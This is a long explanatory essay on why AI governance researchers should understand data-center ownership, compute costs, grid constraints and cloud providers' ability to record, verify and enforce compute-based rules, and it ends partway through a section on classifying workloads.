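# The case for AI governance researchers to learn data-center, cloud and energy economics

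## Why data centers matter for AI governance, and who owns them

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company policies that steer how people build and use AI systems. Many of its proposals apply to computing power, or compute, meaning the operations that chips perform to train and run AI models. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point to two such rules. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, since revoked by his successor, told developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties above 10^25. Both numbers are compute thresholds, above which a legal duty applies. To enforce a threshold, a government depends on chip designers, builders, landlords, utilities and cloud companies. A rule on compute can fail if its author does not know which of them holds the chips, the meter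 readings or the customer's name.

Most of the case for learning how the data-center industry runs comes from two works. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes what data centers are, who owns them, what they cost and what limits their growth. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud companies could do for regulators. The recommendation that governance researchers study data-center, cloud and energy economics is an inference from these works' findings, as neither work gives career advice.

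### From the chip to the AI developer

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divides the compute supply chain into four steps. A company such as Nvidia designs an AI accelerator, a chip specialized for AI work. A manufacturer, usually Taiwan's TSMC, fabricates and packages it. Another firm installs thousands of these chips and provides compute. Finally, an AI developer uses that compute to train or run its models.

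The third step happens in a data center, which consists of hardware (servers and the fast links between them) and what Pilz and Heim call supporting infrastructure: the building and its power, cooling, connectivity, backup systems and security. Owners hardly ever publish how much computing a site can do, so researchers usually go by its power capacity, the electricity it can draw at once, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). This is a rough proxy, since each generation of chips does more with the same electricity. Many developers own none of this and use the cloud, which here means renting hardware remotely and running their own software on it. The industry calls this "infrastructure as a service."

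Heim and colleagues give four reasons to aim rules at compute, rather than at the data and algorithms that AI also needs. Compute is detectable, because training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold. It is quantifiable, in chips or in operations per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few firms, often just one, dominating key steps. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are files that anyone can copy, as Heim also says in a 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument at greater length.

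The argument has limits, which its proponents acknowledge. Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Some powerful specialized models never needed much compute. For example, AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Rules on compute therefore suit a small number of very large models.

It is also easier to detect a data center than to identify who is using it. The chillers that cool a large AI site are big enough to see from orbit, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, but outsiders often do not know whose work runs inside. To identify the responsible company, a regulator has to know who owns what.

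### What *Compute at Scale* counted

Konstantin Pilz spent about 400 hours on the project, half of them writing, with Lennart Heim as his mentor. He worked from public data, talked to industry experts, attended an industry conference in March 2023 and drew on an unfinished 200-hour study by a consultant, William Hodkins. The project was meant to cover the whole industry without examining any part in depth.

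His case for studying data centers starts with compute, a necessary input to AI. Data centers hold compute in bulk, and developers train and run large models almost exclusively in them, which makes them a central link in the compute supply chain. They also offer a way to estimate different actors' capabilities. He considers training large models the most worrying process for safety, so governing the places where it happens could help keep AI development responsible. AI also cannot spread faster than the capacity to run it, so forecasts of data-center growth help estimate how quickly it could spread.

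The first three steps are mostly descriptive and have held up well. The policy argument depends mainly on the fifth, which has the least support because it doesn't specify which firm in the data center would have the duty. Pilz covers governance more fully in a companion piece, *An assessment of data center infrastructure's role in AI governance*.

Public sources in 2023 allowed the report to make only rough estimates of the number of large data centers. Pilz started from 84 sites that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had listed and that looked large. He judged that at least 80% of them, or about 67, could draw more than 100 MW. He assumed that China had half as many, which brought the total to about 100. Adding sites run by Apple, Oracle, colocation firms and others raised the estimate to 140, with a 70% confidence interval of 110 to 225. Global electricity use implied the same upper limit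 of 225. The world's data centers drew about 45 GW, so if the largest sites accounted for at most half of that and drew about 100 MW each on average, there could be no more than 225 of them. For sites of 10 to 100 MW, the size most likely to host an AI cluster at the time, the estimate was about 400, with an interval of 225 to 1,100.

So China accounts for roughly a quarter of the central estimate for the largest sites, and Pilz and Heim acknowledge that the Chinese figure is an assumption. Their public data came mainly from smaller companies and firms that rent out space, and it covered the US and Europe best. Information on sites that companies own and use themselves was rare. The evidence was thinnest for the big technology companies, where most frontier AI work takes place.

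In November 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, opened a public database of large AI sites, built from satellite images, permits and other open sources. Its analysts estimate a site's power from the visible cooling equipment or, where they know the chips, by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. About 80% of the time the estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. In September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Coverage of China remains thin, although in November Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site.

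### Four ownership arrangements

*Compute at Scale* includes a diagram of who owns what in a data center, which is the part of the paper most directly useful for drafting a rule. The diagram separates the supporting infrastructure, the hardware and the use of the resulting compute, and shows four common ways of dividing them. Two involve colocation, in which one company runs the building, power and cooling and others install their own hardware. The last column below adds the firm that would have to comply with a duty on "the data center operator" if a court took the phrase to mean whoever runs the facility.

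| Arrangement | Runs building, power and cooling | Owns the hardware | Uses the compute | Firm the duty reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise data center | AI developer | AI developer | AI developer | AI developer |
| Classic colocation | Landlord | AI developer | AI developer | Landlord |
| Cloud in an enterprise data center | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud customer | Cloud company |
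| Cloud in a colocation data center | Landlord | Cloud company | Cloud customer | Landlord |

Suppose a law requires data center operators to report any customer who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. If a cloud company runs its own building, the law works more or less as intended, because the company owns the servers, has a contract with the developer and can cut off access. If the cloud company rents the space instead, the duty falls on its landlord. The landlord can measure electricity use and control who enters the building, but it does not control the servers and cannot count operations. Its customer is the cloud company, so it may never learn the developer's name.

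A better-drafted rule would name the compute provider, the firm that makes large-scale compute available to AI developers (including a developer that supplies itself). But the landlord is the right target if the aim is physical security or a record of how much electricity a site draws.

Pilz and Heim estimate that data centers are split about 60% enterprise and 40% colocation, but these figures are uncertain. Pilz's impression in 2023 was that large AI clusters were mostly in enterprise data centers, though one expert told him that Microsoft often used colocation when it expanded into new regions. Based on that evidence, someone drafting policy might have treated the landlord as a minor issue.

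### Who owns the largest sites in 2026

That is harder to do now. In late November 2026, Epoch AI counted 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of power for computing hardware, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its computing hardware's power. The five largest data centers appear below, with the users that Epoch AI listed in June.

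| Site | Power for hardware | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus | 676 MW | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Meta's site is the only one in the table where a single company owns the machines and does all the computing. Abilene involves at least three firms: Oracle, OpenAI and Crusoe, the campus's developer, which is not in the table. SpaceXAI, which grew out of Elon Musk's xAI, develops its own models and also supplies computing to Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic is the only user listed for SpaceXAI's older site, Colossus 1.

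The chain can be longer still. At Sines in Portugal, Start Campus runs the site, Nscale owns the hardware and Microsoft uses it. Nscale is a "neocloud", one of the newer and smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers, so even the listed user of a site may be another intermediary. For some sites, only the landlord is public. ABI Research, a market research firm, describes QTS as a colocation operator that is building a $10 billion campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Epoch AI's June projection shows that campus becoming the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity in November 2027, but lists no owner or user.

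Ownership of AI compute has shifted toward private companies, and toward a few of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. It suggested that the shift might be larger, since companies publish less about their systems than public owners do. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use.

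The use of AI compute is less concentrated than its ownership. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used under half. A reporting duty on five owners would therefore cover more compute than a duty on the best-known AI labs, though the labs are the ones that know what they are training. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that Epoch AI has tracked ownership and use in separate datasets since September 2026.

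Epoch AI assigns ownership in these figures without strict legal criteria. Outside investors hold part of some sites through joint ventures or special purpose vehicles (companies set up to hold a single asset), as they will at Meta's planned Hyperion site. The informal labels are good enough for tracking trends, but a statute that used the word "owner" would need to define it.

### The career argument and its objections

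80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, argues for this kind of expertise in general, on the grounds that policy organizations have far more openings for technically trained staff than qualified people to fill them, and that policies everyone supports still fail on technical details. Its main example is Nvidia's response to US export controls. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of chips above a set level of performance. Within months Nvidia was marketing a chip to Chinese customers that had the same underlying design, with one specification altered just enough to fall under the limit. Lehdonvirta and colleagues name two such chips, the A800 and the H800, and add that the US soon extended its controls to both.

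The example favors learning some economics at least as much as it favors a computer science degree, which is slightly different from the lesson 80,000 Hours draws. The drafters presumably had technical help, since they wrote limits in terms of chip specifications, but they misjudged how a supplier with a large market at stake would respond to those limits. Predicting that response takes knowledge of the industry and its incentives. The same applies to the loophole that the US House voted 369–22 to close in January 2026, under which companies could use controlled chips remotely through the cloud without owning them. 80,000 Hours is not a fully independent source on the value of compute expertise, because its job is to recommend careers like these and it thanks Heim for comments on the guide.

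Researchers can ask specialists about matters such as cooling system design, as Pilz did constantly, but they need to know enough to choose the questions and weigh the answers. Someone drafting a rule who has never heard of colocation, for example, will not ask whether the data center's owner can see a tenant's workload. Pilz's experts disagreed even on the price of chips in bulk. Some said that large buyers get considerable discounts, others that cloud companies may pay extra to secure large quantities. Another warned him that big technology companies may have reasons to understate what they invest. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed three people from large cloud companies, among others, and none of their interviewees would or could say how many AI chips a region had.

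Time is a more serious obstacle. Four hundred hours is ten working weeks, and a researcher who works on tests for dangerous model behavior, for example, probably has better uses for them. The case is strong only for people whose proposals depend on compute, and even they can start from what Pilz has already written. Some go much further. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a policy paper for the Carnegie Endowment, includes its own economic model and data-center timelines.

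The figures also go out of date. *Compute at Scale* treated 100 MW as the mark of the very largest sites, and Colossus 2 now has more than twelve times that for its hardware alone. Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first at the start of November 2026, but Colossus 2 had passed it by the end of the month. Some structural claims have lasted better. The division into building, hardware and use still holds after three years of rapid construction, although Pilz's impression that large AI clusters sat mostly in enterprise data centers is now dated. Mainly the questions stay useful, and researchers need to ask them again each time. For similar reasons, Heim and colleagues want any legal rule based on a threshold to include regular reviews.

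A researcher needs only enough depth to trace a proposed duty from the statute to the firm that would carry it out, and to notice when a power or cost figure is off by a factor of ten. 80,000 Hours reports that a bachelor's degree in computer science is often enough to be valued in Washington, and that several experts stressed being able to act as a bridge between technical and policy people. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, a reading list last substantially revised in November 2023, Heim tells readers not to work through the list from start to finish and guesses that chip architecture is irrelevant to most projects.

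Pilz picked an industry, read and interviewed widely for a few months, and published the result, stating its confidence intervals and gaps. 80,000 Hours says that a single substantive, widely read analysis can establish someone as a credible voice. Seven months after *Compute at Scale* appeared, Pilz was a coauthor of the long paper by Sastry and colleagues. Pilz is only one example, and he had Heim as a mentor.

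## What a megawatt of AI computing costs, and how power limits growth

AI data centers use a lot of electricity, but cost figures that Pilz and Heim published in 2023 suggest that it isn't their main cost. If so, energy taxes would do little to slow AI development, and cheap power would do little to attract it.

### One megawatt over four years

Their estimate starts from Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips that cost about $325,000 and could draw 10.2 kW. One megawatt runs 98 of these servers, or about 784 chips, for roughly $32 million. The building and its power and cooling systems add $5 million to $15 million. For electricity, Pilz and Heim take a price of 12.5 cents per kWh, assume that the hardware draws 75% of its maximum on average, and use a PUE of 1.2 to cover cooling and losses:

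1,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.75 × 1.2 × $0.125 ≈ $986,000 a year

They never add these numbers together, so the four-year totals below are an extrapolation from their inputs. The second column repeats the sum with newer figures from Epoch AI, which put the typical capital cost in 2025 at $44 million per MW of server power, including $30 million for hardware. The electricity price of 8.34 cents, utilization of 71% and PUE of 1.14 come from a separate Epoch AI cost model.

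| Per MW of hardware | Pilz and Heim's inputs | Epoch AI's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $32M | $30M |
| Building, power and cooling | $5M–$15M | $14M |
| Electricity per year | $1.0M | $0.6M |
| Electricity as a share of four-year cost | 8–10% | 5% |
| Value that idle hardware loses per year | $8M | $7.5M |

Doubling the price of electricity would therefore add less than a tenth to the four-year cost at 2023 prices, and about a twentieth using the newer figures. The electricity bill is lower in the newer figures mostly because Epoch AI uses industrial prices in the states where companies are building, while Pilz and Heim used a typical US price. If chips lose their value evenly over four years, as the last row assumes, hardware that waits a year for a grid connection loses value equal to at least eight times what its electricity would have cost.

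The sum omits interest, taxes, repairs, water and staff. The 2023 column also omits most of the networking between servers, which one expert told Pilz can cost almost as much as the hardware. Including these would make electricity's share even smaller. But a building outlasts its first set of chips, so charging all of it to four years overstates the total. Leaving the building out of the 2023 sum altogether raises electricity's share to 11%. Epoch AI's full model, which includes financing and spreads each cost over the life of the asset, comes to $8.5 million per MW a year, of which electricity is about 7%. The lifespan of the chips affects the annual cost more than the price of power does. The cost rises to about $13 million per MW if the chips last three years and falls to $7 million if they last seven.

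Electricity is a larger share of costs for cryptocurrency miners than for AI developers. Miners need little backup or security, and experts told Pilz that mining sites can cost as little as $500,000 per MW to build, less than one year's electricity at the 2023 price. Mining has therefore moved to places with cheap energy, such as Kazakhstan. An AI developer with $30 million of chips per MW has much less reason to move for cheaper energy.

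### What a year's delay costs

The figure for idle hardware is the least reliable in the table. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a developer whose grid connection is late may not have taken delivery of them yet. But it certainly loses time in which it could have sold or used the computing.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that loss in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They model a hypothetical 100 MW AI data center over twelve years in each of ten countries. The model sets construction, chips, electricity, staff and taxes against revenue, and assumes that a GB200, one of the Nvidia chips that followed the H100, initially rents for $10 an hour. It discounts future money at about 6% a year, and it averages two cases: one in which the site waits for the grid, and one in which it runs on its own gas generators until the grid arrives. A US site comes out with a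 life-cycle value of about $10 billion. These changes would reduce it:

| Change | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550M |
| Electricity price doubles | $441M |
| State tax incentives end | $338M |
| Three-month delay | $178M |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172M |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that "time swamps every other factor," which is stronger than their numbers support. A permanent doubling of the electricity price costs 80% as much as a one-year delay. The four-year sum made the gap look wider because it counted only four years of electricity bills.

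The $550 million is also close to the loss from discounting alone, since delaying $10 billion by one year at 6% reduces its present value by about $570 million. So the estimate seems to include little for idle chips or for a developer falling behind competitors, although the paper discusses both. A company that pays more than 6% for its capital would lose a larger share of the $10 billion.

Revenue is a bigger uncertainty. In the model, the site earns nearly $200 million a month once it is full, or about $24 million per MW a year, which is almost three times Epoch AI's estimate of the full annual cost. With margins like that, a developer will pay almost any price for power if it can start sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that if rental prices fell close to cost, delay would matter less and electricity costs would matter more. They also find that 5% more revenue would add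 8.5% to a site's value, while moving it from the US to the United Arab Emirates, the top-ranked country, would add only 3.5%.

The country rankings mostly follow building times. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from approval to first operation at 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the US, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The US ranks second, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, with Finland, Canada and India moving ahead of it. Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates in March 2026, and in the model a long war would push the Emirates down to sixth.

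These timelines are judgments rather than measurements. The US figure draws on 20 projects in Epoch AI's database, which may overrepresent large and fast projects. The estimate for grid-connected sites in India rests mainly on two projects by one company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines for every country except the US. Heim and Pilz both commented on the paper, so it is not a fully independent check on their earlier work.

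### Taxes, permits and generators

Even with those doubts, an energy tax seems unlikely to slow AI much. It would have to double the price of power to hurt a project about as much as a one-year delay, which a slow permit or a long grid queue can cause unintentionally. For the same reason, subsidized electricity is a weak way to attract projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call it a waste of money, since a project that can get connected will be profitable anyway. But they estimate that a large tax break, India's twenty-year tax holiday, could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a 100 MW site, about as much as saving a year, though at a high cost to the public.

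Their main recommendation is to shorten the wait for a grid connection. Grid operators could charge developers for holding a place in the queue, because many requests are speculative or duplicates. Industry insiders told them that two-thirds of data-center requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. Texas connects new power plants before it has finished upgrading the transmission lines, and cuts their output when the lines are full. Projects there take two to three years to connect, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the US. Governments could also connect data centers faster if they use clean energy, pay for grid upgrades or agree to cut demand when the grid is under strain.

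AI governance researchers should look most closely at the fast-track proposal. If a year is worth $550 million to a developer, a government that can save it a year has something to bargain with. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest mostly energy and economic conditions, but a government could also add security standards or reporting duties.

Many developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines. For US projects, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 18 months to first operation with on-site power and 30 with a grid connection. But turbines are now scarce too. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), doubts that on-site gas is faster at scale. It calculates that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating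 capacity than its demand for its power to be reliable, and its satellite tracking found that only about a fifth of planned US projects had begun clearing land or building. The 18-month estimate may fit developers who ordered turbines early better than those ordering now.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on building data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that a halt would let authoritarian states take the lead in AI. But their model is just as useful to someone who thinks AI is moving too fast, because it identifies permits and grid connections as where a government could slow it most.

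The stated aim of the reforms is to shift the buildout toward democracies, not to speed it up overall. Whether they would do that depends on whether chips or powered sites are in shorter supply. If chips are, a faster grid connection in Germany mostly attracts chips that would have gone elsewhere, but if powered sites are, it adds to the total. Pilz and Heim tried to answer this question in 2023.

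### The 2023 forecasts

Pilz and Heim thought it unlikely that global data-center capacity could grow by more than 40% a year, even with explosive demand for AI. So far they have been right. The IEA reports that data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and it expects their use to roughly double by 2030, or grow about 14% a year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that the grid capacity US data centers need will grow by 22% a year until 2030.

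AI computing has grown much faster than that. Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by 50% in 2025, according to the IEA, and the capacity of the most advanced ones more than tripled in 18 months. AI-focused sites use about a third of all data-center electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* Together, these figures imply that AI accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in data-center electricity use in 2025, while use at other data centers grew by around 5%. If both rates continued, the industry's overall growth rate would not pass 40% a year until the early 2030s.

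So the forecast was sound, but a researcher who used it as a ceiling on AI would have been badly wrong. Researchers can also easily choose the wrong baseline. Pilz and Heim gave 45 GW for the world's data centers, but about a third of that was cryptocurrency mining, which others, such as Smith and colleagues, leave out.

Another 2023 figure, 20 MW for a typical new data center, is hard to test. It came from a consultant's unfinished report, and the same paper elsewhere gives 10 MW. The 99 AI sites that Epoch AI counted in November 2026 average about 160 MW for hardware alone, but Epoch AI looks for large sites, so this average is weak evidence about the ordinary data centers that companies still build. The claim that builders could typically finish a large project in under a year holds up less well. Carnegie estimates two years for the US, although it usually counts from the announcement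 rather than the start of construction.

Pilz and Heim expected chips to be the tightest limit, ahead of power. Two years later they helped write *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which concluded that power was the tighter limit. If the trends it describes continued, the leading system in 2030 would need two million chips and 9 GW. The chip industry could probably supply the chips, but no existing industrial facility uses close to 9 GW.

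Evidence from 2026 supports both views. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that power is his company's biggest problem, and a Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power for a chip will find a customer. But market analysts told Smith and colleagues that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside each chip, was limiting production. The IEA expects the current shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027.

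These accounts are compatible because chips and memory limit how much AI computing the world can add in a year, while power limits where a company can put it and how much fits on one site. The power limit has not yet slowed the largest projects. At the yearly doubling reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the leading system's power need would have grown from about 300 MW in March 2025 to about 950 MW by late November 2026. Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW by then, not counting cooling.

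### Who pays for the grid

*Who's Paying for the Data Center Next Door?* (Resistbot, 2026) describes two ways a new data center can raise other customers' bills on the grid run by PJM, which serves about 65 million people in the eastern US. First, PJM holds auctions to secure enough power plants for the hottest days, and new demand raises the price everyone pays. Second, utilities build lines and substations for the new site and may spread the cost over all their customers. The Natural Resources Defense Council estimates the effect at about $70 a month for the average PJM household by 2028. Resistbot and the council are both advocacy groups, and NPR's *AI data centers: How much are ratepayers on the hook for?* (Neuman, 2026) found the households' share surprisingly hard to establish.

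The IEA notes that a large, steady customer can lower prices where a grid has spare capacity, by spreading fixed costs over more sales. The risk of higher bills is greatest where supply is tight and the developer has asked for more power than it will use. Data centers often request oversized connections at first and fill them gradually, and someone has to pay for the lines even if the servers are never installed.

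By the autumn of 2026, who pays for data centers' power had become an election issue. In September the US House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by a wide margin. The bill would make state regulators consider charging large customers for the costs they cause, but would not require them to do so. It stalled in the Senate, where Democratic leader Chuck Schumer opposed it. Its sponsor, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, was in a close race against Sherrod Brown, who attacked him for supporting data centers in the past. Days before the election, Harder (2026) warned in *Who pays for the AI power boom?* that decisions on new power infrastructure could affect bills for years.

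Candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills and blamed data centers for them, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats won both houses, and Gioino (2026) writes in *Voters want relief from rising power bills* that they now have to lower bills without stalling the AI investment that is helping drive the economy.

The cost figures suggest that a rule making developers pay for the grid upgrades they need would protect households without doing much to slow AI. Based on Carnegie's estimate of $550 million for 100 MW, a developer could pay up to $5.5 million per MW toward upgrades and still come out ahead if the money brought the connection forward by a year. But if the same rule added a year of hearings, the delay could cost developers more than the charge.

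### What power shows about computing capacity

Researchers who know which chips a site holds can estimate its computing capacity quite well from its power. Pilz and Heim's figure of 784 chips per MW of hardware falls to about 650 per MW when cooling is included. The original Colossus had 200,000 chips of the same generation and needed about 300 MW in March 2025, or 667 chips per MW.

Estimates of a site's computing capacity based on its power get worse every year if the chips are unknown. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Those rates imply that computing capacity per megawatt grows about 43% a year, close to the improvement of roughly 40% that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports. In 2026, a 2023 conversion from megawatts to computing capacity would be too low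 by a factor of nearly three for a site with the latest chips, but might be about right for one with old chips or less efficient Chinese ones.

When a company announces a data center's megawatts, it may mean the power for its hardware, the total with cooling, or the size of the grid connection it has requested. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about 50% of their connection capacity on average, because they keep so much in reserve. A 1 GW connection therefore suggests an average draw of around 500 MW, and the request for a connection may be speculative.

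Electricity use is an even poorer guide to how much computing a site has done. AI servers draw an estimated 20% to 30% of their maximum power while idle. In one of Smith and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, US data centers use the same equipment as in the main forecast but 20% more electricity, because the servers that answer users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle.

A detailed power record can help show that a site is doing AI work, but not whose model is running. The IEA reports that the load at AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second, which does not normally happen at conventional ones. The power available at one site does not cap the size of a training run, because a developer can split the run across several sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that more developers will do this as power gets harder to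 find.

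## What cloud providers can see, verify and refuse

A power record can suggest that a building is running AI, but the cloud provider renting out the chips inside knows who pays for them, how many each customer rents and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using that knowledge to check what AI developers tell governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves.

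The proposal borrows from banking, where banks identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments so the government doesn't have to watch every payer itself. A few compute providers serve many AI developers and already keep billing and usage records. They can also tell which customers are big enough to matter, so they don't have to scrutinize the rest. Heim and colleagues add that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can run banks, which should make the scheme easier to manage. But compute providers usually have to infer what their machines are calculating, whereas a bank sees exactly how much money a customer moves.

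### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. In the securing role, providers would help prevent theft, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Their guards, firewalls and firmware updates can already stop most opportunistic attackers, as long as the developer secures its own software too. These defenses almost certainly can't stop a well-resourced team of experts, such as a government's hackers.

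Record keeping is the easiest role, and Heim and colleagues rate it "highly feasible." A provider would keep each large customer's usage history so that, for example, investigators could trace a harmful model to its developer. Providers already keep such records to bill customers and detect fraud.

Verifying means checking a customer's claims. If a developer says it trained several small models rather than one large one that it would have to report, the provider would check whether the usage fits. Heim and colleagues think a provider can feasibly estimate how much compute a customer used, and can probably confirm who the customer is and whether it is training a large model or deploying one. But the provider can't confirm which data or safety tests a developer used without looking at the developer's code or data.

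Enforcing means limiting or refusing service. A provider could, for example, withhold the chips for a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Closing an account is highly feasible, since providers control the machines and already do it. But providers cannot yet shut off one particular model without inspecting the customer's code or data. Refusing service therefore works better before a training run starts than once a model is in use, when closing the account also stops everything else the customer runs there.

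### What providers already record

These verdicts depend on the data that providers hold, which Heim and colleagues divide into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Already collected? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, IP address | Yes |
| Billing-related technical data | Chips requested, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster data | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes |
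| Server data | How busy each chip and its memory are | By some providers |
| Workload data | Code, training data, settings | No |

Heim and colleagues drew on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers. Six interviews is a fairly small sample, and a privacy policy lists what a company may collect, which can be more than it keeps.

Providers design their services so that they cannot read the last category. Confidential computing might offer a way around this. Chips such as the H100 can run code in a sealed area that the provider can't look into, and the customer could use it to prove a single fact, for example that it ran a certain safety test, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

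### Counting operations

Compute accounting uses the billing data to estimate how many operations a customer has run:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieves. A provider can assume a typical value or estimate it from on-chip counters and memory traffic.

Heim and colleagues say that 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. They don't say what peak speed they assumed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use 989 trillion operations per second for the H800, which has the same peak as the H100. With that figure, the answer is much lower:

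10^26 ÷ (989 trillion × 0.34 × 7,776,000 seconds) ≈ 38,000 chips

The peak also depends on how precise the numbers in the calculation are. Denain and Wu use 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion for less precise 8-bit ones. The table keeps utilization at 34% and converts chips to power using Pilz and Heim's figure of 784 chips per MW.

| Assumed peak, operations per second | H100s needed for 90 days | Power before cooling |
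|---|---|---|
| 630 trillion (implied by the figure of 60,000) | 60,000 | 77 MW |
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 38,000 | 49 MW |
| 1,513 trillion (8-bit) | 25,000 | 32 MW |

A provider that checked only customers with at least 60,000 H100s could therefore miss one that crossed the threshold with 40,000. A rule that relies on compute accounting should state which peak throughput to use. The level of the threshold matters even more. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth of the hardware, or about 3,800 H100s and 5 MW at the 16-bit peak, so it affects many more customers.

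The executive order also told companies to report any computing cluster that could exceed 10^20 operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. It takes about 100,000 H100s to reach that speed, at 989 trillion operations per second each. The 38,000 chips in the example have less than 40% of that speed but can still perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, and about 9,400 chips could do it in a year. A developer would still have had to report the training run, but the government might have had no record of the cluster to check the report against. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the limit would miss some clusters capable of training frontier AI. Anyone drafting a replacement for the revoked order should check that its two thresholds match.

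If a provider counts everything a customer runs, the total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run on its machines. This can show that a small customer hasn't trained a model above a threshold such as 10^26 operations there, but it is almost no help in judging a large one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 34% utilization, they would perform 10^26 operations in about two days. Most of this work isn't the kind of run that a threshold covers. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12% and 23%.

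One provider's count can also be too low, because large developers rent from several companies. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, so none of them sees all of its work. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share usage data in a form that protects customers' privacy, but note that this could raise antitrust problems.

### Telling training from other work

For large customers, the provider also needs workload classification, which means inferring what kind of task a customer is running without reading its code or data. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to be recognizable by tens of thousands of chips in fairly constant use, regular traffic between them, and little contact with the internet.

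Their main evidence comes from MIT. Tang, Chen and colleagues released sensor records from 3,430 labeled jobs covering ten model architectures (*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, 2022). Weiss, McDonald and colleagues then trained classifiers on the chips' utilization, memory use, temperature and power draw (*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, 2022). The best classifiers identified the model with at least 95% accuracy.

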